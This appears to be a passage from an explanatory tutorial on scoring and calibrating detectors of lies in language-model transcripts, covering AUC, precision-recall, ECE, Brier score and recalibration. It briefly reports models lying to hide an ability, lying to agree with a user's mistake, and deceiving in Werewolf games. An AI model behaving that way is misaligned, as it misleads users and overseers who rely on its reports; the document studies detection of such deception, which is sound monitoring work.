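An AUC below 0.5 means that lies tend to score lower than honest transcripts. With an AUC of 0.3, the detector scores the lie above the honest transcript in 30% of pairs, and changing the sign of every score would raise this to 70%. A detector with an AUC of 0.1 is therefore far more informative than one with an AUC of 0.5.

Hopkins and colleagues prompted Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to say whether a transcript contained a lie. The lowest AUC they report for it is 0.46, which is close enough to 0.5 that it may reflect random guessing. An AUC well below 0.5 may mean that somebody swapped the labels, or that the detector relies on a cue that points the other way in the new transcripts. For example, a detector that relies on length will rank the new transcripts backwards if lies were longer than honest replies in its training data but are shorter in the new transcripts.

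Reversing a detector's scores to correct a swapped label is harmless, but a researcher who reverses them only because the test AUC was below 0.5 has fitted the detector to the test data. Over the 210 possible orders of four lies and six honest transcripts, random scores average an AUC of 0.5. Reversing them whenever AUC is below 0.5 raises that average to 0.66. An auditor with unlabelled transcripts can't tell that the scores need reversing, and would clear the lies and investigate the honest replies.

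### Precision-recall curves and rare lies

AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so some researchers prefer the precision-recall curve, which does. It plots precision against recall (another name for the TPR) as the threshold changes.

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that the precision-recall plot is more informative than the ROC plot when positives are rare. One of their examples is a point on an ROC curve with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 16%. With 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest transcripts, that point gives 500 hits and 160 false alarms, a precision of about 75%. With 10,000 honest transcripts, there are 1,600 false alarms and precision falls to about 25%, but the ROC curve stays the same.

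They also tested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, a kind of small regulatory molecule, on 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUC, 0.772, but nearly twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. Random scores would give a precision-recall area of about 0.008, the base rate of real genes in the set.

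McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision-recall curve isn't always a better measure than AUC when positives are rare. Their main argument is that the two areas differ mathematically in which ranking mistakes they penalise most, and that the rarity of positives doesn't determine which mistakes matter. They found the claim that the precision-recall area is better for rare positives in 424 papers, of which 167 cite nothing for it and another 135 cite only works that don't make it.

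The ten transcripts illustrate the argument. The detector makes two mistakes between neighbours in the ranking: C, which is honest, sits just above the lie D, and E, also honest, sits just above the lie F. A common way to compute the precision-recall area is to lower the threshold to each lie in turn, note the precision, and take the mean. For A, B, D and F the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, with a mean of 0.854. Correcting one mistake at a time gives:

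| | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.875 | 0.854 |
| C and D swapped | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| E and F swapped | 0.917 | 0.888 |

Each correction raises AUC by 1/24, but correcting the mistake nearer the top raises the precision-recall area almost twice as much. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally, and conclude that the precision-recall area suits cases in which false alarms are a serious problem and only the top of the ranking gets follow-up. When a miss is the worse error, they recommend AUC, because the lies a user would miss are the ones with low scores.

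They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups with a higher base rate. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. At each step, several random changes were compared and the best was kept. Choosing by precision-recall area made the ranking within the 1% group worse, while choosing by AUC improved the ranking within both groups. The effect was milder on real datasets, and mixed where the groups had similar base rates. It could still matter for deception detectors, because lie rates vary widely between settings. In the tests of Hopkins and colleagues, every model lied more than 76% of the time in settings that gave it a reason to hide an ability, but less than about 32% in settings that tempted it to agree with a user's mistake.

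The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mostly discuss what a reader can learn from a plot about a particular use, while McDermott and colleagues mostly discuss which single number to use when choosing between models. An auditor who expects lies to be rare needs to see precision, but can use the ROC curve and the formula for precision in the previous section to draw a precision-recall curve for any base rate. At an FPR of 1% and a base rate of 1%, Early has a precision of 24% and Late has a precision of 4%.

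### Hand's objection

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) makes the more fundamental criticism that AUC evaluates each classifier by a different standard, like measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

The argument starts by supposing that a missed lie is m times as bad as a false alarm. For the ten transcripts, a threshold of 0.25 gives two false alarms and a threshold of 0.75 gives two misses, so the lower threshold is better if m is above 1 and the higher one is better if m is below 1. Each value of m thus has a best threshold, and an average over thresholds is also an average over values of m. Hand shows that AUC amounts to such an average, with weights that depend on how the classifier's own scores are distributed. The weights should not depend on the classifier, because a missed lie is equally bad whichever detector misses it. In one of Hand's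 examples, two classifiers both have an AUC of 0.75, but the case in which both errors are equally bad gets about 70% of the weight for one classifier and none for the other.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier, which can reverse the ranking that AUC gives. He compared two classifiers on a small set of bank customers, and the one with the lower AUC (0.567 against 0.591) had the higher H measure (0.038 against 0.035). Both were barely better than chance, so this example shows that reversals happen, but not that they are common or large.

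Flach and colleagues offer two replies. The count of pairs involves no costs and means the same for every classifier, so Hand's objection applies only to AUC as a summary of classification. Even there, it assumes that users always find the best threshold for their costs. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen transcript, and all relative costs are equally likely, the average loss depends on AUC in the same way for every classifier. In terms of balanced accuracy, for a large test set:

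average balanced accuracy = 1/4 + AUC/2

This answers the objection that AUC is incoherent, but the average includes many thresholds that no sensible user would choose, so even a perfect detector scores only 75% on it. Flach and colleagues also point out that the weights in the H measure are arbitrary, and Hand agrees.

If one detector's ROC curve is above the other's everywhere, that detector is better whichever side of the dispute is right. But this may be unusual. Hand cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best at every threshold. When the curves cross, as those of Early and Late do, the choice of detector depends on which errors matter, and a reader who sees only equal AUCs can't tell that there is a choice to make.

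Hand later accepted AUC as coherent for screening, in which limited resources allow a close look at only a fixed share of cases (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2013, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*). The budget then sets the threshold, and AUC compares all classifiers under the same assumption, that every budget from reading nothing to reading everything is equally likely. Hand and Anagnostopoulos think this is seldom if ever realistic. An auditor of a widely used model might be able to read only 1% of its transcripts. If 1% of the transcripts are lies, that auditor would find about 29% of the lies with Early and 4% with Late.

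## What are calibrated probabilities, and how are they checked?

Whether a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of a lie is a matter of calibration, which AUC doesn't measure. A detector is calibrated on a set of transcripts if, for every probability p that it gives, a share p of the transcripts with that probability are lies. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* uses the same condition for medical predictions. Written for lies, it is:

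P(lie | score = p) = p

The left-hand side is the chance of a lie among transcripts with a score of p.

Calibration applies to groups of transcripts with the same score. Suppose a detector gives 0.7 to 50 transcripts about mathematics, 25 of which are lies, and to 50 about history, 45 of which are lies. Since 70 of the 100 are lies, the detector is calibrated at 0.7, even though its probability is too high for mathematics and too low for history. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call this moderate calibration in *Calibration*, a guide for medical researchers. Strong calibration, which they consider utopian, would require the right probability for every combination of the features that a model uses. Moderate calibration can fail when the mix of transcripts changes. If the new transcripts were all about mathematics, only half of those with a score of 0.7 would be lies.

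People who act on wrong probabilities can make bad decisions. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models that predict the risk of heart disease and rank patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The first was well calibrated, while the second overestimated risk. If treatment were recommended above a predicted risk of 20%, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second would select 206.

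Many papers also use "calibration" to mean moving a threshold, which can greatly change a detector's verdicts without changing its scores. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the Apollo probe, they found that the original code apparently set the threshold from single-token scores instead of averages over whole replies. Correcting this reduced the TPR on a set of role-plays from 96% to 73.2%.

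### Calibrated but useless

A detector that gave each of the ten transcripts a probability of 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated on them, because four of the ten are lies. Its AUC would be only 0.5, because all its scores are tied. An auditor could learn the base rate from these scores but couldn't use them to choose which transcripts to read.

Even this detector is calibrated only if its constant output matches the base rate of lies in the transcripts it judges. If 1% of them are lies, a constant 0.4 is far too high.

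### Drawing a reliability diagram

The ten transcripts are too few to check calibration. Only one of them scores 0.9, so the share of lies at that score can only be 0% or 100%. The usual solution is to group transcripts with similar scores and plot the results on a reliability diagram.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 transcripts, of which 218 are lies. First sort the transcripts into groups by score, here five groups of equal width. Then calculate the mean score and the share of lies in each group:

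| Mean prediction | Transcripts | Lies | Observed share of lies | Prediction minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 105 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| All: 0.376 | 1,000 | 218 | 0.218 | 0.158 |

The last step is to plot each group as a point, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share of lies on the vertical axis. A calibrated detector's points lie on or near the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Here the points are (0.1, 0.02), (0.3, 0.10), (0.5, 0.25), (0.7, 0.45) and (0.9, 0.75), all below the diagonal, so the detector overstates the chance of a lie in every group. A histogram of the scores usually goes underneath to show how many transcripts are in each group, because a point based on 100 transcripts is less certain than one based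 on 400.

The points rise from left to right, so the detector still ranks well. Counting pairs within a group as ties, it puts 149,138 of the 170,476 pairs in the right order, which gives an AUC of about 0.875. (The ranking within groups could move the true figure a little either way.)

However, an auditor who took the probabilities at face value would expect about 196 lies among the 240 transcripts in the two highest groups, when there are actually 150. An auditor who wanted to read only transcripts that were more likely than not to be lies would also wrongly include the group at 0.7, where only 45% are lies.

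### Expected calibration error

The most common summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between prediction and outcome, weighted by the size of each group. With n_k transcripts in group k out of N in total:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |mean prediction in group k − observed share of lies in group k|

For the 1,000 transcripts:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.16 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.14 × 0.15 = 0.158

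The detector's probabilities are off by about 16 percentage points on average, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE). This equals the gap between the mean prediction and the base rate (0.376 − 0.218) only because the predictions are too high in every group. If they were too high in some groups and too low in others, the errors would partly cancel in the overall gap but not in ECE.

ECE and AUC can rank detectors very differently. *HalluScan* (2026) compares six ways of detecting hallucinations on 600 model responses. The best-calibrated method, SemE, had an ECE of 0.083 but ranked only fourth by AUC. SC, which had the second-highest AUC, had an ECE of 0.372. The comparison somewhat favors SemE, because its ECE was calculated on corrected scores. Neither method detected hallucinations well, since even SC's AUC was only 0.638.

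### The choice of groups

ECE depends on how the researcher groups the transcripts, so a researcher could describe the calibration of the same ten scores as nearly perfect or very poor. ECE is 0.025 with two groups split at 0.5, 0.145 with five groups of width 0.2, and 0.305 with ten groups of width 0.1. These calculations place a score that falls on a boundary in the higher group. Placing it in the lower group changes the five-group ECE to 0.185.

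More data helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows that reliability diagrams for the same forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, over one rainy season differ drastically depending on whether the forecasts are split into 9, 10 or 11 groups.

Wide groups can hide errors. If a detector overstates the chance of a lie in half of a group and understates it by as much in the other half, the two errors cancel. Narrow groups can show errors that don't exist, because they contain fewer transcripts and the observed share of lies can differ from the prediction by chance, even when the detector is calibrated. In a group of ten transcripts that each have a true probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the share of lies differs from 0.5 by 0.12 on average. In a group of 100, the average gap is 0.04. ECE ignores the direction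 of each gap, so these chance gaps add up across groups instead of canceling.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with scores distributed like those of a real image classifier. They drew 200 cases at a time, used the common choice of 15 groups of equal width, and repeated this a million times. The calculated ECE was consistently large, although the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE overstates error most for the best-calibrated detectors.

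Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with groups that contain equal numbers of cases than with groups of equal width. They also found that the best number of groups increases with sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper limits on the bias for both kinds of group and uses them to find the number of groups that keeps the limit lowest.

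Roelofs and colleagues' method keeps adding groups as long as the observed share never falls from one group to the next. To test whether this matters in practice, they used both the usual ECE and their version to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. They chose the best method for three of the ten using the usual ECE, and for seven using their version. They estimated which method was best from fitted curves.

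### A monotone fit instead of fixed groups

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan do away with the choice of groups. They assume only that a higher score never means a lower chance of a lie, and find the rising curve that fits the outcomes best. The procedure has the name "pool adjacent violators", and it is easy to follow on the ten transcripts. List them from the lowest score to the highest, with 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply:

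0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1

Wherever a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average, and continue until the list never falls. The lie F (0.3) comes just before the honest E (0.4), so both become 0.5. The same happens to D (0.6) and C (0.7):

0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1

The diagram plots these fitted values against the original scores. Its flat stretches serve as groups, here 0.05 to 0.2, 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.8 to 0.9. The data determine these groups, so two researchers with the same transcripts will get the same diagram.

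Even if a detector is calibrated, ten transcripts that it scores at 0.8 could all contain lies by chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add consistency bands around the diagonal. They assume that the forecasts are calibrated, simulate new outcomes from the stated probabilities, refit the curve many times, and mark the range that contains 90% of the simulated curves at each score. A curve that leaves this band is hard to explain by chance. The band gets narrower with more transcripts.

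Assuming a rising curve is reasonable for most detectors, but the assumption can fail on new transcripts. If a detector ranks them backwards, the fitted curve becomes nearly flat, like that of a detector with no information. An AUC well below 0.5 would distinguish the backwards detector.

Fitting a monotone curve doesn't remove all of the bias either, because the error is measured on the same transcripts used to fit the curve. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes fitting the curve on some of the data and measuring the error on the rest. A poor fit can then only lower the estimate, so this method is more likely to miss a calibration error than to report one that doesn't exist.

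### Calibration-in-the-large, intercept and slope

A reliability diagram shows where a detector's probabilities are wrong, but comparing many detectors requires a few numbers that also show the direction of the error. ECE measures only the size of the error, so it would be 0.158 whether the detector overstated or understated the probability for every group by the same amounts.

Calibration-in-the-large compares the mean prediction with the overall share of lies. For the 1,000 transcripts, the mean prediction is 0.376 and the share of lies is 0.218, so the detector predicts about 1.7 times as many lies as there are. This comparison doesn't require grouping the predictions, but it is the weakest test of calibration because large errors in opposite directions can cancel. The detector for the ten transcripts passes it, with a mean prediction of 0.425 and a share of lies of 0.4.

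Even this simple comparison requires trustworthy labels. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest. After every statement, the speaker reported privately whether it was deceptive, and the other players rated their suspicion from 0 to 1. Their ratings of the secret team's statements averaged 0.53. The paper's table of roles lists 56 of that team's 74 statements (76%) as deceptive, which would mean that the other players were too trusting. But according to the abstract, the team was deceptive in only 31% of turns, so the other players would have been too suspicious.

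The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the detector's own probabilities. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives the standard form, in which both sides are log-odds:

ln(odds of a lie) = α + β × ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of 0.5 are 0, those of 0.9 are 2.2 and those of 0.1 are −2.2. If the detector is calibrated, the two sides match with α = 0 and β = 1. The slope is the fitted value of β. For the intercept, researchers usually fix β at 1 and fit α alone. (Some papers use "calibration-in-the-large" for this intercept as well as for the comparison of means.)

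These are the shares of lies that would go with each stated probability for several values of the intercept and slope:

| Intercept | Slope | At 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 | Curve on the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | on the diagonal |
| −1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.77 | below it throughout |
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.96 | above it throughout |
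| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | flatter, crossing at 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.99 | steeper, crossing at 0.5 |

A negative intercept means the detector overstates the chance of a lie, and a positive one means it understates it. A slope below 1 means its probabilities are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of predictions for surgical patients, gives the example of a model that predicts nearly 100% where the observed risk is 75%, and nearly 0% where it is 25%. A slope above 1 means the probabilities are too close to the middle.

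If each of the 1,000 transcripts is assigned its group's mean score, the intercept is about −1.19 and the slope about 1.11. Because the slope is close to 1, the detector's calibration error is almost entirely a shift in log-odds. Multiplying all the stated odds by e^(−1.19), or 0.30, would correct most of it. A score of 0.5 would become 0.23, close to the observed frequency of 0.25.

Both errors often occur together. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In the test it had an AUC of 0.69, a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63. The negative intercept shows that the model overestimated risk, and the slope below 1 shows that its predictions were too extreme.

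A negative intercept usually means overestimation, but the sign is easy to misread. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports an intercept of −1.83 and a slope of 0.56 on 160 women, 23 of whom developed the condition. The paper interprets the intercept as underestimation and describes the mean prediction as well below the observed 14.7%. However, its ECE of 0.341 supports overestimation. ECE (as defined above) can't exceed the mean prediction plus the observed share, so it would be below 0.294 if the mean prediction were below 14.7%.

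The name "calibration slope" is also misleading, because a detector can have a slope of exactly 1 and still overstate every probability, as the second row of the table shows. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 medical papers that used the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Even a good intercept and a good slope don't guarantee a good curve, because errors that alternate between too high and too low along the curve can cancel in the fit. Van Calster and colleagues recommend looking at the curve too if there is enough data to draw one.

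### The Brier score and log loss

The measures so far describe calibration alone, so the detector that always gives the base rate does perfectly on them. The Brier score measures the overall quality of the probabilities instead. It is the mean squared difference between the probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest transcript:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

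The squared errors for the lies A, B, D and F are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49. For the honest transcripts C, E, G, H, I and J, they are 0.49, 0.16, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025. The sum is 1.4425, and dividing it by the ten transcripts gives a Brier score of 0.144. A lower Brier score is better. Transcripts F, a lie with a score of 0.3, and C, an honest reply with a score of 0.7, account for about two-thirds of the total.

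For comparison, always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the base rate. Always predicting the base rate b gives b × (1 − b), which is 0.24 here.

Squaring the errors makes it best to give the true probability. If a transcript's true chance of being a lie is q and the detector gives p, the expected squared error is:

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The expected Brier score is lowest when the detector gives the true probability. By contrast, a detector can improve its average absolute error by giving probabilities that are too extreme. For a transcript with a true probability of 0.3, giving 0.3 produces an expected absolute error of 0.42, while giving 0 produces only 0.3. Statisticians call measures such as the Brier score strictly proper, because only the true probability gives the best expected result.

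Log loss is another strictly proper measure. If a detector assigns probability p that a transcript contains a lie, the transcript contributes −ln(p) if it does and −ln(1 − p) if it is honest. Log loss is the mean of these contributions. For the ten transcripts it is 0.436, compared with 0.673 for assigning 0.4 to every transcript.

The two measures differ mainly in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. If the lie F had a score of 0.001 instead of 0.3, the Brier score would rise from 0.144 to 0.195, while log loss would more than double, from 0.436 to 1.006. With a score of exactly 0, log loss would be infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of infinite log loss from solar flare forecasting. A Korean forecast, ASSA, had a better Brier score than an Irish one, MCSTAT (0.184 against 0.193), but its log loss was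 infinite, while MCSTAT's was 0.587.

Whether one such mistake should outweigh everything else is a matter of judgement. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to take small differences between small probabilities so seriously. But the Brier score can be too lenient about such mistakes. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the example of an event with a true chance of 10%. A prediction of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a prediction of 25%. An auditor who skips every transcript with a probability of 0 would probably prefer the detector that gives 25%, which also has the better expected log loss.

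### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes the split for grouped predictions. With p_k for the mean prediction in group k, o_k for its observed share of lies and b for the base rate:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

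reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (p_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (o_k − b)²

uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the share of lies in each group is from the base rate, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every detector tested on the same transcripts.

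If we again use each group's mean as the score of all its members, the Brier score for the 1,000 transcripts is 0.0300 − 0.0636 + 0.1705, or about 0.137. If the detector instead gave each group a score equal to its observed share of lies, reliability would be 0 and the Brier score would fall to 0.107. AUC would still be 0.875, because the order of the groups wouldn't change.

Murphy's split is exact only if all the transcripts in a group have the same score. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan avoid this restriction with their monotone fit. They define miscalibration as how much the Brier score falls when the fitted values replace the original scores. For the ten transcripts, the fitted values have a Brier score of 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.044. Discrimination, their counterpart of resolution, is how much lower the Brier score is for the fitted values than for the base rate, which is 0.24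 − 0.1 = 0.14.

### A lower Brier score with worse calibration

A detector can have a lower Brier score than another despite worse calibration if its resolution is high enough to compensate. On the 1,000 transcripts, a detector that assigns every transcript a probability of 0.218 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.170. The detector that overstates the probability in every group has a Brier score of 0.137.

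Real forecasts show the same pattern. Among the solar flare forecasts, SIDC had a better Brier score than ASSA (0.172 against 0.184, where lower is better). SIDC's miscalibration was twice as high (0.014 against 0.007), but its better discrimination (0.053 against 0.035) more than made up for that.

Miscalibration can also cancel out good discrimination. In the study of rain in Niamey, the forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always giving the base rate. A statistically corrected version discriminated less well (0.030 against 0.044) but had much lower miscalibration (0.018 against 0.066), so its Brier score improved to 0.232.

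Agarwal and colleagues correctly define suspicion scores as calibrated when, for example, about 60% of cases given a suspicion of 0.6 involve deception. But they measure calibration with the Brier score, and a low Brier score could reflect good ranking as much as accurate probabilities.

A simulation by Hoessly shows that two sets of predictions can have the same Brier score but differ in calibration. It used 1,000 cases with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to every true probability gave a median Brier score of 0.176, and so did adding or subtracting 0.1 at random. The first set of predictions is too high almost everywhere. In the second, the errors balance at every stated probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so the predictions are calibrated over most of the range. The scores match because each prediction is wrong by the same amount in both sets, and the Brier score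 doesn't depend on the direction of the error.

Brier scores from different sets of transcripts are even harder to compare, because uncertainty changes with the base rate. If 1% of transcripts are lies, a detector that always outputs 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.0099, far below the 0.144 of the detector for the ten transcripts, even though it can't distinguish lies from honest replies. Scores can be hard to compare even when base rates are equal, since one set may contain more ambiguous cases. In another of Hoessly's simulations, about half of the cases were positive in both of the settings compared. Perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.200 when most true probabilities were near 0.5, while predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 had a lower median of 0.179 when the true probabilities were spread evenly.

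## Why can a detector rank lies well and still give wrong probabilities?

A ranking depends only on which transcripts score higher than others. Probabilities also depend on the size of the scores, on how common lies are and sometimes on which subject model wrote the reply. Any of these can change with little effect on the order, so AUC can stay high while the probabilities become wrong. The usual remedy is recalibration, in which a researcher uses transcripts with known labels to fit a map from scores to probabilities, without changing the detector. Whether this works depends on what made the probabilities wrong.

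### Scores that are too low but in the right order

Halving the ten scores leaves AUC at 0.875 but lowers accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 from 8 of 10 to 6 of 10. The mean prediction also drops from 0.425 to 0.2125, well below the 40% of transcripts that are lies, and the Brier score worsens from 0.144 to 0.206. The total squared error falls from 0.74 to 0.19 for the honest transcripts but rises from 0.70 to 1.88 for the lies.

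Real probes can also rank well and give wrong probabilities. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* had a mean AUC of about 0.92 over six test sets, but their calibration curves were mostly above the diagonal, which means they usually understated the chance that a conversation was high-stakes. The researchers wanted to send the most uncertain conversations to a slower, more expensive classifier. They couldn't assume that these had scores near 0.5, so they sent the ones closest to the median score. That is reasonable when half of the conversations are high-stakes, as in their test sets. But if 1% of transcripts were lies, the median transcript would be an ordinary honest one, not an uncertain case.

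### Three ways to recalibrate

Evaluators who knew that the scores had been halved could double them. Usually they don't know how the scores are distorted, so they have to estimate the distortion from labelled transcripts.

Platt scaling does this with a logistic regression that has a single input, the detector's score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

Here q is the new probability. For a probe, z can be the weighted sum. For a detector that outputs a probability s, z is usually the log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). The number a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them up or down. Fitting finds the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the labelled transcripts. When z is the log-odds, a and b are the calibration slope and intercept, fitted together. If a is positive, the order of the transcripts doesn't change.

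Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fixes b at 0 and sets a to 1/T. A temperature T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5 and one below 1 pushes it away, but no temperature can move a probability across 0.5.

Isotonic regression here fits a monotone function that maps old scores to new ones. The same fit can replace the fixed groups in a reliability diagram.

All three methods, fitted to the halved scores of the ten transcripts, give these results:

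| Transcript | Truth | Original | Halved | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | lie | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 1 |
| B | lie | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 1 |
| C | honest | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| D | lie | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| E | honest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| F | lie | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| G and H | honest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0 |
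| I | honest | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0 |
| J | honest | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.144 | 0.206 | 0.147 | 0.192 | 0.100 |

Platt scaling, with a = 1.88 and b = 2.19, nearly recovers the original scores and restores accuracy to 8 out of 10. Temperature scaling hardly helps, because all the halved scores are below 0.5 and even the best temperature, about 1.5, leaves them there.

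Isotonic regression has the best Brier score, but the comparison is biased in its favor because it was fitted and scored on the same ten transcripts. It assigns the lowest scores a lie probability of exactly 0, based on just four honest transcripts. If a new lie scored that low, the log loss would be infinite. Isotonic regression also creates ties, which can change AUC slightly. Here AUC rises from 0.875 to 0.917, but only because the method was fitted and tested on the same data.

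Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared several recalibration methods on image and text classifiers. For one network that sorts pictures into 100 classes, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 16.5% to 5.0% with isotonic regression and to 1.3% with temperature scaling. A single temperature was enough because the network's main fault was overconfidence. They fitted each method on held-out examples from the same collection as the test examples. They explicitly assume that both sets come from the same distribution, but new transcripts often come from a different distribution than the examples used for fitting.

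### A changed base rate

A detector trained on equal numbers of lies and honest replies learns probabilities suited to data in which half of all replies are lies. If lies are rarer where it is used, the probabilities of lying it gives will be too high, even if it recognises lies as well as before.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. With b for the base rate, the odds that a transcript with score s is a lie are:

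P(lie | s) / P(honest | s) = [P(s | lie) / P(s | honest)] × [b / (1 − b)]

The first bracket shows how much more common the score is among lies than among honest transcripts. The second is the odds of a lie before anyone has looked at the score. If only the base rate changes, only the second bracket changes, so the correction is:

corrected odds = stated odds × [b_new / (1 − b_new)] ÷ [b_old / (1 − b_old)]

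Suppose the detector was trained on transcripts of which half were lies, and it gives a new transcript a 0.9 probability of being a lie. That probability is odds of 9 to 1, and the base odds in training were 1 to 1. If 1% of the new transcripts are lies, the new base odds are 1 to 99. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Stated probability (trained on 50% lies) | At 10% lies | At 1% lies | At 0.1% lies |
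|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

When 1% of transcripts are lies, a transcript is therefore more likely a lie than not only if the detector gives it a probability above 0.99. Correcting for the base rate multiplies all the odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking or AUC. In log-odds, the correction adds a constant, here about −4.6. Platt scaling can learn this constant as b, but temperature scaling can't.

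The correction makes the strong assumption that new lies get the same spread of scores as the lies in training, and new honest transcripts the same spread as the honest ones in training. If the training lies all followed an order to lie and the new ones didn't, a score of 0.9 may no longer be nine times as common among lies as among honest transcripts. In that case, the correction will still give 0.083, but the true probability will be different.

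A user also needs to know the new base rate. One estimate comes from the share of transcripts that the detector flags, by rearranging the formula from the discussion of balanced accuracy:

b = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, a flagged share of 1.94% implies a base rate of 1%. But when lies are rare, a small error in the FPR can greatly change this estimate. If the FPR on the new transcripts is actually 2%, the detector flags 2.93% of them, and the formula gives a base rate of about 2%, twice the true value. Another approach is to guess the base rate, correct every probability to match, take the mean of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing.

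Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this repeated correction on judge models that estimated the probability that another model's answer was correct. On artificial data in which only the share of correct answers changed, correcting with the true share improved the mean Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173, and correcting with a share estimated from unlabelled data improved it to 0.214. They then moved the judges between real tasks, such as from mathematics to summarising. There, applying the estimated correction on top of Platt scaling gave a mean Brier score 0.023 worse than using the judges' raw scores. So the correction works when only the base rate changes, but moving to a new kind of question seems to change more than that.

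### Overconfident probes

A linear probe often has more inputs than there are training transcripts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the model behind the high-stakes probes, each layer produces 8,192 numbers for every token. When inputs outnumber transcripts, some set of weights almost always classifies every training transcript correctly, even if the labels are random.
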